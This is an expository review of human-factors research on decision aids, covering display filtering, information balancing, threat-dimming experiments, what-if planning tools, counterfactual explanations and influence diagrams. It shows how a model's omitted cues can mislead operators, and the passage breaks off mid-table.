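These formulas depend on the same model that produces the aid's advice. If the model doesn't contain a cue, the cue can't change any of the model's probabilities, so its EVRI is zero. Subtracting the time needed to read the cue makes its net value negative, so a display that follows the formula would hide the cue, however important it is.

EVDI can do worse when its model leaves out relevant evidence. For example, a technician might note that a valve was slow to close before launch, but the model cannot use such notes. It puts the probability of a fault at 0.05, when the correct probability given the note is 0.3. An engineer who read the note would realise this and shut the engine down.

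| | Expected cost of continuing | Cost of shutting down | Value of showing the note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| According to the model | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| In reality | 30 | 10 | +20 |

The model's probabilities imply that the note would push the engineer into a needless shutdown, so the filter treats useful information as harmful. This can happen only if the software's model of the user takes the note into account. The Shuttle trainers made their user models by cutting down the full model, which removes distinctions but adds none. With a user model made this way, the note would have a value of zero, minus a penalty for reading it, and the filter would still hide it.

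Horvitz and Barry also propose looking for the smallest set of readings that leads to the action the full model prefers. Showing only those readings saves the operator time if the model is right, but if it is wrong, the display leaves out evidence against its mistake, so the operator's agreement does very little to confirm the recommendation. In the Mars-landing experiments, by contrast, the evidence against a wrong recommendation stayed on the screen.

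Horvitz and Barry recognise the problem of incomplete models but leave it to future work. They say they are exploring ways for a display to allow for gaps and inaccuracies in its model, and they want software that can assess its confidence in a diagnosis. They think it would be valuable to combine that assessment with knowledge of when a person is likely to understand a situation better than the computer.

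Several features of Vista limited the damage a poor model could do. Its networks included the ways sensors fail, because experienced engineers know, for example, that a reading suggests a broken sensor if it rises when the physical quantity can only fall. A network without that knowledge could mistake a sensor fault for an engine fault. Engineers could also call up anything the display had left out. Finally, Horvitz and Barry describe highlighting readings as more conservative than removing them. Highlighting keeps a reading on the screen even if the model undervalues it.

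Software that recognises targets and marks them in a soldier's view performs poorly on objects unlike those in its training data, and its mistakes can increase false alarms and narrow the user's attention. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* therefore proposes using the algorithm's epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. A filter could use this uncertainty to hide an object only when the model is confident that it doesn't matter. If the cut-off for a threat is 4 on a seven-point scale, an object rated 3 ± 0.5 could fade into the background, while one rated 3 ± 2 would stay bright. This should help with unfamiliar objects, but it wouldn't help with an object that looks ordinary on every cue in the model and is dangerous because of a cue outside it.

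### Balancing information without probabilities or cue weights

Horvitz and Barry's formulas require probabilities for every fault and utilities for every outcome, which designers often don't have. Canellas and Feigh (2017), in *Heuristic Information Acquisition and Restriction Rules for Decision Support*, asked what an aid should show or hide when those numbers are unavailable. Their four rules for choices between two options require only a record of which facts are known and which are missing. The rules aim to balance the information between the options and within each cue.

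Canellas and Feigh describe that balance with two measures. Information imbalance measures how unevenly the known facts are divided between the options, which might be two airports to which a flight could divert. Complete attribute pairs are cues whose values are known for both options.

| Cue | Airport 1 | Airport 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Known | Known |
| Weather | Known | Missing |
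| Runway length | Known | Missing |
| Fuel supply | Missing | Known |

Three facts are known about the first airport and two about the second, so the imbalance is one. There is one complete pair. Learning the weather at the second airport would remove the imbalance and complete another pair. Learning about fuel at the first would also complete a pair, but would increase the imbalance to two. If no further facts are available, the aid can remove the imbalance by hiding the weather at the first airport.

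Hiding a true and relevant fact can help an operator who handles missing information badly. Suppose two airports each have six possible advantages, which are equally important and each present with probability one half. The operator knows which of the six the first airport has, but knows about only one of them at the second. The operator chooses the airport with more known advantages and tosses a coin if they tie. The table gives the average number of advantages at the chosen airport. Choosing at random would give 3.00.

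| How the operator treats a missing fact | All seven known facts shown | Only the matching pair shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As the absence of an advantage | 3.10 | 3.25 |
| As an even chance of an advantage | 3.55 | 3.25 |

An operator who treats missing facts as disadvantages nearly always chooses the first airport, only because more is known about it. Hiding five of the six facts about that airport makes the comparison fair and improves the choice. But it worsens the choices of an operator who allows sensibly for missing facts.

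Canellas and Feigh tested their rules by simulating a range of decision strategies in 15 environments drawn from the real world. With almost every combination of rule and strategy, hiding information according to the rules was more likely to increase accuracy than to reduce it. With every combination, acquiring information according to the rules increased accuracy more than acquiring other information. The result for hiding does not show that accuracy improved on average, because the gains could be more frequent than the losses but smaller. If hiding raised accuracy by 1 percentage point in 60% of cases and lowered it by 5 points in the other 40%, the average effect would be a loss of 1.4 points.

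An earlier simulation by the same group reached a similar conclusion. In *Decision Making with Incomplete Information Dataset*, Feigh, Canellas and Chua (2014) compared strategies that weigh all the cues with simpler ones, such as counting the cues in favour of each option. The simpler strategies could be more accurate with less total information if that information was better balanced.

Canellas's doctoral dissertation, *Decision making with incomplete information* (2017), studied the effect of balance more widely, using 18 variations of decision strategies and millions of simulated decisions. How a strategy estimated missing values mattered most. When the estimates were accurate, only the total amount of information made a meaningful difference to decision accuracy. When they were inaccurate, strategies did better if the known facts were balanced between the options and within the cues.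 The two rows of the airport table show the same contrast on a small scale.

Canellas's study with human participants partly contradicted the simulations. The balance of information should not have affected people with accurate estimates of the missing values, but it affected them in the same way as it had affected simulated strategies with inaccurate estimates. Canellas suggests that some distributions of information may simply be difficult, and argues that aids should change the display to avoid them. If he is right, balancing the information may help more people than the simulations implied, including some whose estimates are accurate.

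Research on shoppers suggests one possible reason. According to *Incomplete Information Consumer Choice*, people tend to give more weight to attributes they know for every option than to those they know for only some. They also tend to interpret missing values in favour of the option that is better on the shared attributes. An operator with these tendencies could have an accurate estimate of a missing value and still fail to use it properly.

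*Understanding and Supporting Decision Making in Denied and Degraded Environments*, a later dissertation from Canellas's university, Georgia Tech, gives more direct evidence that these methods help people. It found that total information, complete pairs and imbalance each predicted people's accuracy across six studies. It also tested two aids, one that modified the information and one that predicted options, and both significantly increased accuracy and reduced response times.

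Neither the rules nor these findings solve the problem of the missing cue. The rules use no cue weights, so they avoid errors from misspecified weights, but they still need a list of cues, and anything not on the list stays off the screen. The rules also ignore what a fact means. If the aid has data showing that the first airport's runway is closed but none on the second's, a rule for balancing the display could hide the closure. A designer would need to exempt facts that rule out an option, and identifying those facts requires some of the knowledge about importance that the rules were meant to do without.

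### Dimming less threatening aircraft in a Navy simulation

The best behavioural evidence for filtering comes from air defence, where officers on a ship watch many aircraft and must respond quickly to the few that may be dangerous. St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays*, gave 27 experienced US Navy users a realistic simulation of this task. An algorithm continuously assessed the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. The researchers compared this display with one that dimmed nothing.

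Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, describe how a Navy algorithm of that period scored threats. Feher also worked on the dimming experiment, but it may have used a different scoring method. Liebhaber and Feher based their algorithm on interviews and experiments with Navy personnel, who used 18 cues in all but usually only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft.

1. The algorithm starts with a template for the type of aircraft, such as a commercial airliner. The template contains a baseline threat rating and the expected range for each cue.
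2. It checks the six most important cues, which are the aircraft's country of origin, its electronic identification signal, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a commercial air route and its radar emissions.
3. Each value raises or lowers the rating, which runs from 1 to 7. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8.
4. If all six cues are as expected, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it checks further cues until the aircraft fits the template again or there are no more cues to check.

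Liebhaber and Feher compared the algorithm's ratings with those of 17 experienced participants and found a correlation of 0.708 (p = 0.022). A correlation of that size with that p-value implies only about ten cases, presumably aircraft, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.14 to 0.93. The algorithm's ratings did fall within the range of variation among the experts.

An algorithm that agrees with experts can also be wrong. Liebhaber and Feher found that people kept to their initial template when the data contradicted it and often explained the contradiction away. An algorithm that copies expert judgement may copy such habits too, and would then dim the aircraft that officers tend to overlook. Visible weapons are one of the 18 cues but not one of the first six, so the stopping rule could also let an armed aircraft that otherwise behaved like an airliner get a low rating without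 any check for weapons.

In the dimming experiment, responses to threatening aircraft were 25% more timely with the dimmed display than with the ordinary one. The benefit was greatest for threats towards the edges of the screen, and 25 of the 27 participants preferred the dimmed display. Participants distrusted the algorithm's assessments and made spot checks, which St. John and colleagues considered appropriate. Dimming had "very little effect" on which aircraft participants judged to be significant threats, and St. John, Manes and colleagues reported no effect at all in a 2004 conference paper on the experiment.

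This result is encouraging because the filter sped up responses without much changing people's judgement. It is less informative about aircraft that the algorithm scored wrongly, since these may have been a small part of the task. An average response time can hide a filter's failures, just as overall accuracy can. Suppose officers take 100 seconds to respond to each threat without the filter. With it, they take 70 seconds for the nine out of ten threats that stay bright, but 120 seconds for the one that the algorithm wrongly dims. The average falls to 75 seconds, a 25% improvement, even though officers respond 20% more slowly to the threat that was wrongly dimmed.

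The amount of dimming also matters. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes a related experiment that compared medium and high cut-offs for dimming aircraft. The next table illustrates the effect of the cut-off on a screen with 50 aircraft, five of them real threats. It assumes that ratings average 5.5 for the threats and 3 for the other aircraft, with a standard deviation of 1 for each group.

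| Aircraft dimmed if rated below | Aircraft still bright | Real threats dimmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 11.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The higher cut-off leaves a much simpler screen, but it dims almost five times as many threats. The best setting depends on how well officers notice a dimmed threat, which probably varies with their experience. The dimming experiment tested only experienced Navy users, so their spot checks are weak evidence of what a trainee would do.

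Spot checks are also slow if officers choose aircraft at random. The lower cut-off dims about 38 aircraft. Checking them all at 15 seconds each takes nine and a half minutes, so a dimmed threat would wait nearly five minutes on average. At 480 knots it would cover almost 40 nautical miles in that time. Officers must therefore use their own knowledge to decide where to look, and they can do so only if the display gives them information to base that decision on. St. John, Manes and Osga argue in *A "Trust But Verify" Design for Course of Action Displays* that automation of complex mental tasks is bound to be incomplete or too simple. To make checking easier, the guidelines in *Air Threat Assessment* suggest a window that would open when an officer selects an aircraft. It would list all the cues used in the rating, with bars showing how much each one raised or lowered the rating.

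### Why dimming is safer than removal

When an aircraft is dimmed, the screen still shows its position, course and speed. An officer who sees it turn towards the ship can become suspicious without knowing anything about the algorithm. If the display had removed the aircraft, the officer would need some other reason to suspect that it was there, even if a single click could bring it back.

Dimming information may also give designers much of the benefit they want from removing it. *The role of highlighting in visual search through maps* (Martens, Wickens and colleagues, 2004) reports two experiments in which people dispatched vehicles using a cluttered map. The researchers varied the brightness of the vehicles in one experiment and of the destinations in the other. Some questions required attention to only one of these categories, while others required combining the two. People did best on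 both kinds of question when one category was dimmer and the other stayed fairly bright. Martens and colleagues concluded that designers can declutter a display without erasing anything.

The map in the experiments dimmed a whole category, such as all the vehicles, so people knew what dimness meant. The Navy algorithm judged each aircraft separately, and some of those judgements could be wrong. The map experiments therefore support dimming as a way to reduce clutter, but they don't show how well people recover when a filter dims the wrong object.

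Keeping information in view also seems to have helped in a small test of military command displays. In *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025), users understood the situation better when labels showed the relevant probabilities without users having to hover over a symbol. The test compared only two designs and did not include a context-sensitive filter, so it is modest support for leaving important information visible.

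Emphasising one object has risks even when everything else stays on the screen. Conejo (1998), in *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition*, studied people who used a map to find a target in a simulated view from an aircraft. When the map highlighted a target, it was the correct one 60% of the time. In some of the remaining cases, the correct target wasn't in view. Correct highlighting brought no significant benefit over no highlighting, while incorrect highlighting made performance worse. Conejo advised against highlighting targets unless the highlighting was guaranteed to be accurate.

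A guarantee is a stricter standard than most filters need. If correct highlighting saves b seconds and incorrect highlighting adds c seconds, highlighting saves time on average when it is correct in more than c/(b + c) of cases. If a correct highlight saves 1 second and an incorrect one adds 4, that threshold is 80%. Where an incorrect highlight could lead a pilot to attack the wrong target, lost time is not an adequate measure of the harm, and the required accuracy is far higher. Conejo's participants were not significantly faster with correct highlights, perhaps because the highlights were wrong so often that participants had little reason to look there first. Users would probably trust a more accurate filter more and save more time with it, but its rare mistakes might then do more harm.

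## What-if tools in flight planning and production planning

A what-if tool lets operators put their own questions to a model, whereas a filter determines what they see before they ask anything. *Inductive Model Analysis Systems*, a paper on software for exploring models, describes decision-makers who change the inputs and rerun a model many times to gain insight into the system it represents. Each run shows them how the model behaves, which is also how the system behaves only where the two match.

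The software computes f(x) for the present inputs and f(x′) for the changed ones, using the same f both times. Operators can discover what f does by varying one input and watching the output. A traveller could discover this way that the hotel site's scores keep rising right up to the tracks. But the traveller would already have to know that this is wrong, because the tool shows what the model assumes, not whether that is true.

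If a model omits a cue, the operator has no input to vary for it and could run the model many times without noticing the omission. To detect it, the operator would have to compare predictions with past outcomes or notice that the cue is not among the inputs.

The omission can also distort the tool's answers about the remaining cues. Suppose A and C in the three-cue example tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5. If a model is fitted to past cases without C, A's weight will include part of C's effect and become 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. That weight is good for predicting cases as they come, but people use the tool to ask what-if questions. If a manager asks what would happen if she raised A by one unit and left C alone, the tool will show a gain of 0.8 when the actual gain would be 0.6, overstating the benefit by a third.

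### Thirty pilots and three versions of a planning tool

Airline crews and dispatchers often have to change a flight's route after take-off, usually because of weather. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave this task to 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Their software, the Flight-Planning Test Bed, showed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. Pilots could put up to four routes on the map and compare their arrival times, remaining fuel and distances.

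The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions.

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the software worked out the altitudes, times and fuel.
- The constraints version added a search function. The pilot set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept, and the software found the shortest route within those limits.
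- The automatic version had both of these tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened. The suggestion assumed that the pilot wanted no turbulence and no precipitation.

After about 90 minutes of training and practice, every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud. The table shows how many pilots, out of ten, made each choice.

| Flight and choice | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
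| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portland to Northbrook: the software's route close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet: the more efficient northern detour | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: the software's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans: the shorter northern detour | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The Oakland flight shows why it helps to have software propose routes. A line of storms lay across the flight path. The detour around its southern end looked easier, but it ran into headwinds, used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own routes, four chose the southern detour and three never opened the wind display. The search function accounted for the wind whether or not the pilot considered it.

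For the San Antonio flight, the same function produced a bad route. Thunderstorms were scattered across a wide area, some with tops at 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's ceiling. The software suggested going east, through a gap between two severe storms. Its model treated the forecast as certain, so it counted the gap as clear air, but summer storms in Texas are volatile and the two could have merged. Pilots who relaxed the software's limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation got a better route to the west.

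The model left out the uncertainty of the weather forecast, and a rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that errors in the forecast position of a storm's edge have a standard deviation of 20 miles. A route 60 miles from the nearest storm has about a 0.1% chance of ending up inside it. A route through a gap between two storms, with 20 miles to spare on each side, has a 16% chance of meeting each storm and, if the errors are independent, a 29% chance of meeting at least one. The software would report no precipitation on either route, and redrawing the route would not reveal the difference in risk. The controls that Layton and colleagues describe let pilots change the route, the altitude and the constraints, but not the weather. A control for moving the storms 20 miles to either side would have let pilots check whether a route would stay clear if the forecast was wrong.

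### How an early suggestion affected the pilots' reasoning

In the Portland case, seeing the software's route made pilots search less. Four of the ten sketchers worked out routes both north and south of the storm. None of the other 20 pilots did, although those using the constraints version saw a suggestion only when they asked for one.

Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one decision about the route. North of the storm, pilots who drew the route leg by leg had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or continue east first. To decide, they zoomed in, saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm, and began to ask what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted. Six of them chose a more cautious northern route. Of the 20 pilots with the search function, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and judged it fine. They had the same weather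 data, but their task did not require them to decide where to turn. The researchers had not foreseen this effect, and they criticise themselves for overlooking the uncertainty just as those pilots had.

No harm followed in this case, since all of the chosen routes were reasonable. In the San Antonio case, the pilots with the automatic version searched more than the others, so the same explanation does not fit. Nine of the ten worked out routes of more than one kind, compared with five pilots with the sketching version and three with the constraints version. Several of the nine drew a western route but rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They then returned to the eastern route, which had been on the screen all along, without examining the storms on either side of it. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western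 route.

The suggestion seems to have led pilots to accept the eastern route by default and to require a justification only for the western one. A what-if tool can make this worse because it makes it easy to find faults in the alternative. When pilots checked the western route, the screen showed the turbulence, which was in the model. No check could reveal the danger of the eastern route, because the model did not include it.

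Sketching did not guarantee a good plan either. One sketcher chose the eastern route without any suggestion, by picking one navigation point at a time and never comparing whole routes. Another went east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have needed. That pilot is one of the nine sketchers who did not choose the software's route, so the figures for accepting the poor suggestion leave out at least one poor plan.

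The numbers are also small. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the San Antonio choices. Fisher's exact test comparing four pilots out of ten with one out of ten gives p = 0.30, and the 95% confidence interval for the four out of ten is 12% to 74%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the study by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment. The ratio is right, but one case with ten pilots per version cannot establish that the design caused the difference. The pilots' recorded reasoning is better evidence than the count because it shows how some of them arrived at the bad route.

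Layton and colleagues object to calling this over-reliance, since the pilots clearly considered alternatives. The four pilots did over-rely on the software under the definition used here, but the objection is sound in that the term doesn't explain why they did. A designer who read only "over-reliance" might add a warning to be more careful, while one who knew about the fork in the Portland case might have the software offer its best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. The researchers suggest this, along with an alert for routes that pass too close to a developing storm. They tested neither idea, and they caution that pilots might fixate on whatever set of routes the software offers.

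The Albuquerque case, with a single storm near Dallas, showed no clear effect of the design. The northern detour saved 368 pounds of fuel and three minutes, but it passed on the side the storm was moving towards. A third of the pilots went south for the extra safety. Because there were so few sensible routes, a suggestion could do little to mislead pilots, and neither the northern nor the southern route was plainly wrong.

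Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes for a living and used the same three designs. They concluded that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and the alternatives. By "brittleness" they mean such software's failure in situations its designers didn't anticipate. According to Hayes, Larson and Ravinder's summary of the study, the tool improved users' average performance in finding fuel-efficient routes but sometimes made particular users perform worse when the software was brittle.

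Airlines have since bought software that makes suggestions unprompted. Aerospace America reports that Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions from one such program, Flyways, in a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The acceptance rate does not show whether they rejected the right suggestions.

### Critiquing, in which the operator decides first

If an early suggestion shapes the operator's judgement, the software could hold its comments until the operator has worked out an answer. In this design, called critiquing, the software comments only where that answer conflicts with its model. Smith's *Personal favorites from our work at OSU* lists two papers on critiquing that he wrote with Guerlain and others. The 1996 paper concerns brittle expert systems in immunohematology, the laboratory testing of blood for transfusion, and the 1999 paper evaluates interactive critiquing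 as a form of decision support.

Critiquing preserves what the sketchers gained in the Portland case, because the operator must look at the evidence to produce an answer. It has an advantage over recording a provisional decision, as every participant did in the Mars-landing experiments, because a critiquing system need not interrupt unless it detects a problem. The operator can also check an objection to a particular step more easily than a rival plan.

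However, the critic still uses the same model. If a critic that treated forecasts as certain had reviewed the sketchers' routes to San Antonio, it would have accepted the one poor eastern route without comment and might have objected to turbulence on the western ones. If it had objected to the other nine sketchers' routes and three of them had switched to the eastern route, four of the ten would have flown it, as many as with automatic suggestions. Commenting second protects the operator's first judgement, but the final choice depends on whether the operator can tell good criticism from bad.

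A pilot who has learned that the critic warns about bad routes may take the absence of a warning as approval, but the critic cannot warn about dangers that its model leaves out. Readers of breast X-rays face the same problem when they search unmarked areas less closely.

### Production planning and the illusion of control

The pilots loved the Test Bed. One wished his airline had it in operations and said, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." This is weak evidence that a what-if tool improves decisions. The best-known reason to doubt such praise comes from production planning. In experiments published in 1994, Fred Davis and Jeffrey Kottemann, joined in one paper by William Remus, had people plan a factory's production with and without what-if analysis. The tool made people more confident in their planning than their results justified. Kottemann, Davis and Remus attributed this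 to an illusion of control, in which people believe they have more influence over an outcome than they do.

A made-up example shows how a what-if tool could produce that illusion. A factory planner must choose how many units to make next month. Each unsold unit costs $10, and each unit of unmet demand costs $30. The forecast is 1,000 units, but actual demand is normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 100. Like the flight-planning software, the what-if tool treats the forecast as certain.

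| Units made | Cost the tool predicts | Average cost in reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | $3,000 | $3,330 |
| 1,000 | $0 | $1,600 |
| 1,070 | $700 | $1,270 |
| 1,100 | $1,000 | $1,330 |

Because shortages cost three times as much as leftovers, the best plan is to make about 1,070 units. The tool leads the planner to choose 1,000, which costs about a quarter more on average. The case for 1,000 appears stronger with each plan the planner tries, because every move away from it raises the predicted cost. But all the runs rest on the same assumption, so twenty of them don't provide twenty independent pieces of evidence.

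Factory results will not quickly correct this. The plan for 1,000 units is cheaper whenever demand is below about 1,018, which happens in 57% of months, so a planner who compared the two plans after each month would find the tool right more often than not. The plan for 1,070 wins on average only because its savings in the other months are larger. Those savings vary so much that the average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 57 months, which makes the tool's limits harder to learn from feedback than a route recommender's.

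A planner who distrusted the tool could still use it to find the fault. For a plan of 1,000 units, the tool gives a cost of $1,000 if the planner enters a forecast of 900 and $3,000 if the planner enters 1,100. Falling 100 units short costs more than making 100 too many, which is a reason to make a few more than 1,000. This works only if the tool lets the planner change the forecast as well as the plan, and the planner thinks to do so. Most people use a planning tool to look for a better plan, not for the conditions under which a good plan fails. The tool could prompt them to look for those conditions, for example by showing each plan's cost under low, middling and high forecasts together.

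### Feedback can teach the model, including its mistakes

One reply to results like these is that the tools lacked the right feedback. A what-if tool shows operators the effects of the changes they choose to test, but not how far their plan is from the best one or which changes would improve it. In *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, Kayande and colleagues (2009) tested both kinds of feedback in a decision support system (DSS), another name for a decision aid.

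Together, the two brought users' mental models (their understanding of how the factors affect the outcome) closer to the model in the aid. Either kind by itself had little effect. This makes sense because a user who learns only that a better decision exists has a reason to think harder but doesn't know what to change, and a user who receives corrections without knowing how much they would help has little reason to study them. The closer match led users to rate the aid more highly.

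Kayande and colleagues designed their feedback for cases where the model is good but people don't understand the aid's advice, feel unsure of it and leave it unused. When the model is misspecified, the same feedback would teach people the model's error. The factory tool would show a planner who had correctly chosen 1,070 units that a plan $700 cheaper existed and that reaching it meant making 70 fewer. Following this feedback would raise the average cost from $1,270 to $1,600. A planner who learned the lesson would keep making the mistake even without the tool.

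The difference is whether feedback comes from the model or from the world. The route-recommender participants learned about their aid's faults from the world. The factory example shows that feedback from the world can be slow and noisy, which is why designers are tempted to use feedback from the model instead. As a compromise, the aid could show how far off its past predictions were beside its corrections, for instance that actual costs over the past year exceeded predicted costs by $1,600 a month. A planner who saw that figure next to a predicted cost of zero would at least know that something was missing.

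*DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions* (Lilien et al., 2004) reports the reverse of the illusion of control. In a laboratory, participants decided how to allocate sales effort and which customers to target. Those with a high-quality, model-based aid made objectively better decisions than those with only Microsoft Excel, but they didn't necessarily think better of their decisions or of how they had reached them. Expert judges standing in for top management also found it hard to tell how good the decisions were.

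Excel is also a what-if tool of a sort, since a spreadsheet recalculates when the user changes a number. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of a good model than for the value of being able to try things out. Lilien and colleagues want designers to make the benefit visible so that managers will use such aids, partly by giving feedback on the likely outcomes of different options. That is reasonable when the model is good. But users could not perceive a real improvement, and in production planning they perceived one that wasn't there, so a developer can tell whether a tool works only from the quality of the decisions people make with it.

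### Counterfactual explanations and the effect of giving users control

Recent work on what-if questions mostly concerns models that learn their relations from data, so an operator cannot simply read them. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have altered the model's prediction, such as the extra income that would have got a refused loan approved. The software searches for a change that produces a given result, whereas in a what-if tool the user picks the change and the software finds the result.

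Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, a study from Karlsruhe, asked whether people understand a model better if they control this search. Their software looked for changes that reversed a yes-or-no prediction while keeping this distance small:

distance = Σ_i w_i × |change in feature i| / (range of feature i)

Suppose the prediction would flip if feature A rose by 10 on a range of 100, or if feature B rose by 4 on a range of 20. With equal weights, the distances are 0.1 and 0.2, so the change to A ranks first. If the user triples A's weight, the distance for A becomes 0.3 and the change to B ranks first. The new weight changes which of the model's boundaries appears on the screen but leaves the model itself unchanged.

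Sixty-four technical and engineering students took part in the experiment. Each spent 30 minutes with ten data points, trying to work out which of five unnamed features affected a sixth. Three of the five did. All participants could generate as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked. In one group the weights stayed fixed, in another the software set them at random, and in the third the participants set them with sliders, which could also exclude a feature altogether. Kölmel and colleagues tried to keep the information equal across the groups because earlier comparisons had often given people with interactive explanations more information than people with static ones.

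| Average result | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-reported understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (out of 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Overall exploration score | 63 | 99 | 124 |

People with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed weights, but the differences in tested understanding of the model and in satisfaction were not significant. They found the task more demanding and frustrating, and they rated their own understanding lower. This is roughly the reverse of the illusion of control, because the people with the most control felt least sure that they understood, while performing about as well as everyone else.

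With about 21 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in tested understanding between user control and fixed weights runs from about −1.2 to +0.7 points out of ten. The problem was also fairly easy, and all the groups did well. The paper is unclear about how the sliders behaved. It first states that a higher setting makes a feature less likely to change, then that the highest setting corresponds to a weight near zero, which would put almost no penalty on changing the feature. If the instructions got this backwards, that could explain some of the frustration.

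Participants with sliders excluded features from a third of the available settings, compared with 14% when the software chose at random. Kölmel and colleagues interpret this as a way of managing complexity. Excluding features simplifies the screen, but users have to choose what to exclude before they know which features matter. Someone who excludes a feature will see no counterfactuals that change it, and may conclude that it has no effect.

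Kölmel and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with mixed results for understanding and satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues found in 2019 that sliders improved both tested and self-reported understanding of a model for student applications, but users needed more time. Bove and colleagues found in 2022 that an interactive display for an insurance model raised satisfaction without improving tested understanding. In a 2025 experiment by Suffian and colleagues, counterfactuals that responded to users' feedback led to better tested understanding, satisfaction and trust than ordinary ones. The interactive versions also gave extra information, which may partly explain the positive results.

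None of this shows that people make better decisions. The Karlsruhe participants made no decisions with the model, and someone who learns a misspecified model perfectly can still make errors by following it. Liu and colleagues (2021) did measure decisions, and found that people with interactive explanations did no better than the AI alone, though they rated its help more highly for some of the models. More encouragingly, *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) reports that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21% compared with feature-importance scores in a clinical experiment by Lee and Chew.

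### A counterfactual that named the wrong cue

Kuhl and Bush ran an experiment in which explanations concealed the gender bias of an "AI assistant". Participants played hiring managers and chose between pairs of candidates, each shown with a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. They judged 20 pairs alone, 20 with the assistant, and 20 more alone. The assistant was a simple script. When a pair consisted of a man and a woman, it recommended the man to half of the participants and the woman to the other half, regardless of the candidates' scores. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a one-line counterfactual stating that the other candidate would have been recommended with, for example, a higher score for education.

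Only eight of the 294 participants in the main analysis noticed a systematic bias. When the candidates were comparable, participants followed the assistant about 70% of the time, and the explanations did not significantly change that rate (p = 0.12) or participants' trust. These figures measure agreement. Because the candidates had similar merit, no individual choice was clearly wrong, and the error lay in the pattern across choices.

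The explanations did seem to affect what people did afterwards. Participants who saw no explanations later shifted their unaided choices towards the gender that the assistant had favoured, while those who saw explanations shifted the other way, a significant interaction (p = 0.003). That test covers only the 130 participants who had seen equally qualified pairs both before and after using the assistant. Kuhl and Bush suggest that participants were reacting against the assistant's preferences, perhaps without knowing it. Their data cannot confirm this, and a shift towards the opposite bias does not show that judgement became fairer. A company that measured only agreement or trust while people were using the assistant would have missed both shifts.

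The counterfactuals were also false. The script did not use the scores in any mixed pair, so no improvement in education would have changed its recommendation. Participants could not discover this because they received only a finished sentence, which they could not test. With a what-if tool, a participant could have raised the rejected candidate's education score to the maximum and seen the recommendation stay the same. The participant could also have swapped the photographs, left the scores alone, and seen the recommendation reverse. The script used gender, but the explanation omitted it. Trying out alternatives can expose this kind of fault if the tool runs the real model and lets the operator change every input the model uses.

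## Influence diagrams that show what a model includes

A what-if tool lets an operator test the inputs a model has, but doesn't show which inputs the model lacks. A diagram of the whole model might help the operator notice what is missing. Decision analysts, including Ronald Howard of Stanford University and James Matheson, developed the influence diagram in the mid-1970s as a compact way to represent a decision. It has three kinds of node, and the meaning of an arrow depends on the kind of node it points to.

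| Node | What it stands for | What an arrow into it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision (rectangle) | A choice the operator makes | The operator will know this fact when choosing |
| Chance (oval) | An uncertain quantity | Its probabilities depend on the node at the other end |
| Value (often a diamond) | The result the operator cares about | The result depends on the node at the other end |

### A diagram for a blocked railway line

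Suppose a broken-down train blocks a line, and a controller must either hold the trains behind it or divert them along another route. The value node is the average delay. Arrows run into it from the decision, the time needed to clear the line and congestion on the diversion. An engineer on site estimates the clearance time, so one arrow runs from the clearance time to the estimate and another from the estimate to the decision. No arrow runs directly from the clearance time to the decision, because nobody knows the actual time yet.

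A fuller diagram would add a node for whether a driver who knows the diversion is available. This also affects the delay, because train drivers may need to have learned a route before they can drive on it. For example, holding the trains might delay them by 40 minutes on average. Diverting them might delay them by 25 minutes if a suitable driver is available, which is true 60% of the time, and by 70 minutes if they must wait for one.

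| Diagram | Best policy according to the diagram | Actual average delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
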